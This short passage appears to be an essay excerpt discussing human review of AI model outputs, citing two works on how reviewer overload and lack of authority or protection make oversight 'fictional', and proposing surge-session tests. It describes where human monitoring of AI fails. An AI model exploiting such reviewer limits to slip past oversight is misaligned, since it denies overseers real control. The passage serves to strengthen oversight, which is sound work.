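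*Flow-by-Flow* criticises oversight rules for assuming that reviewers can examine what they approve, whatever the volume. A team that reliably detects anomalies at 50 cases an hour may not at 200, so the number of reviewers on duty is weak evidence that oversight works. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is present but can't exercise independent judgement. It recommends that organisations test whether reviewers have enough expertise, time, evidence and authority, and whether their employer protects them when they object. A surge session can test most of these but not the protection, which an organisation could assess by looking at how it treated the last reviewer who wrongly stopped the model.
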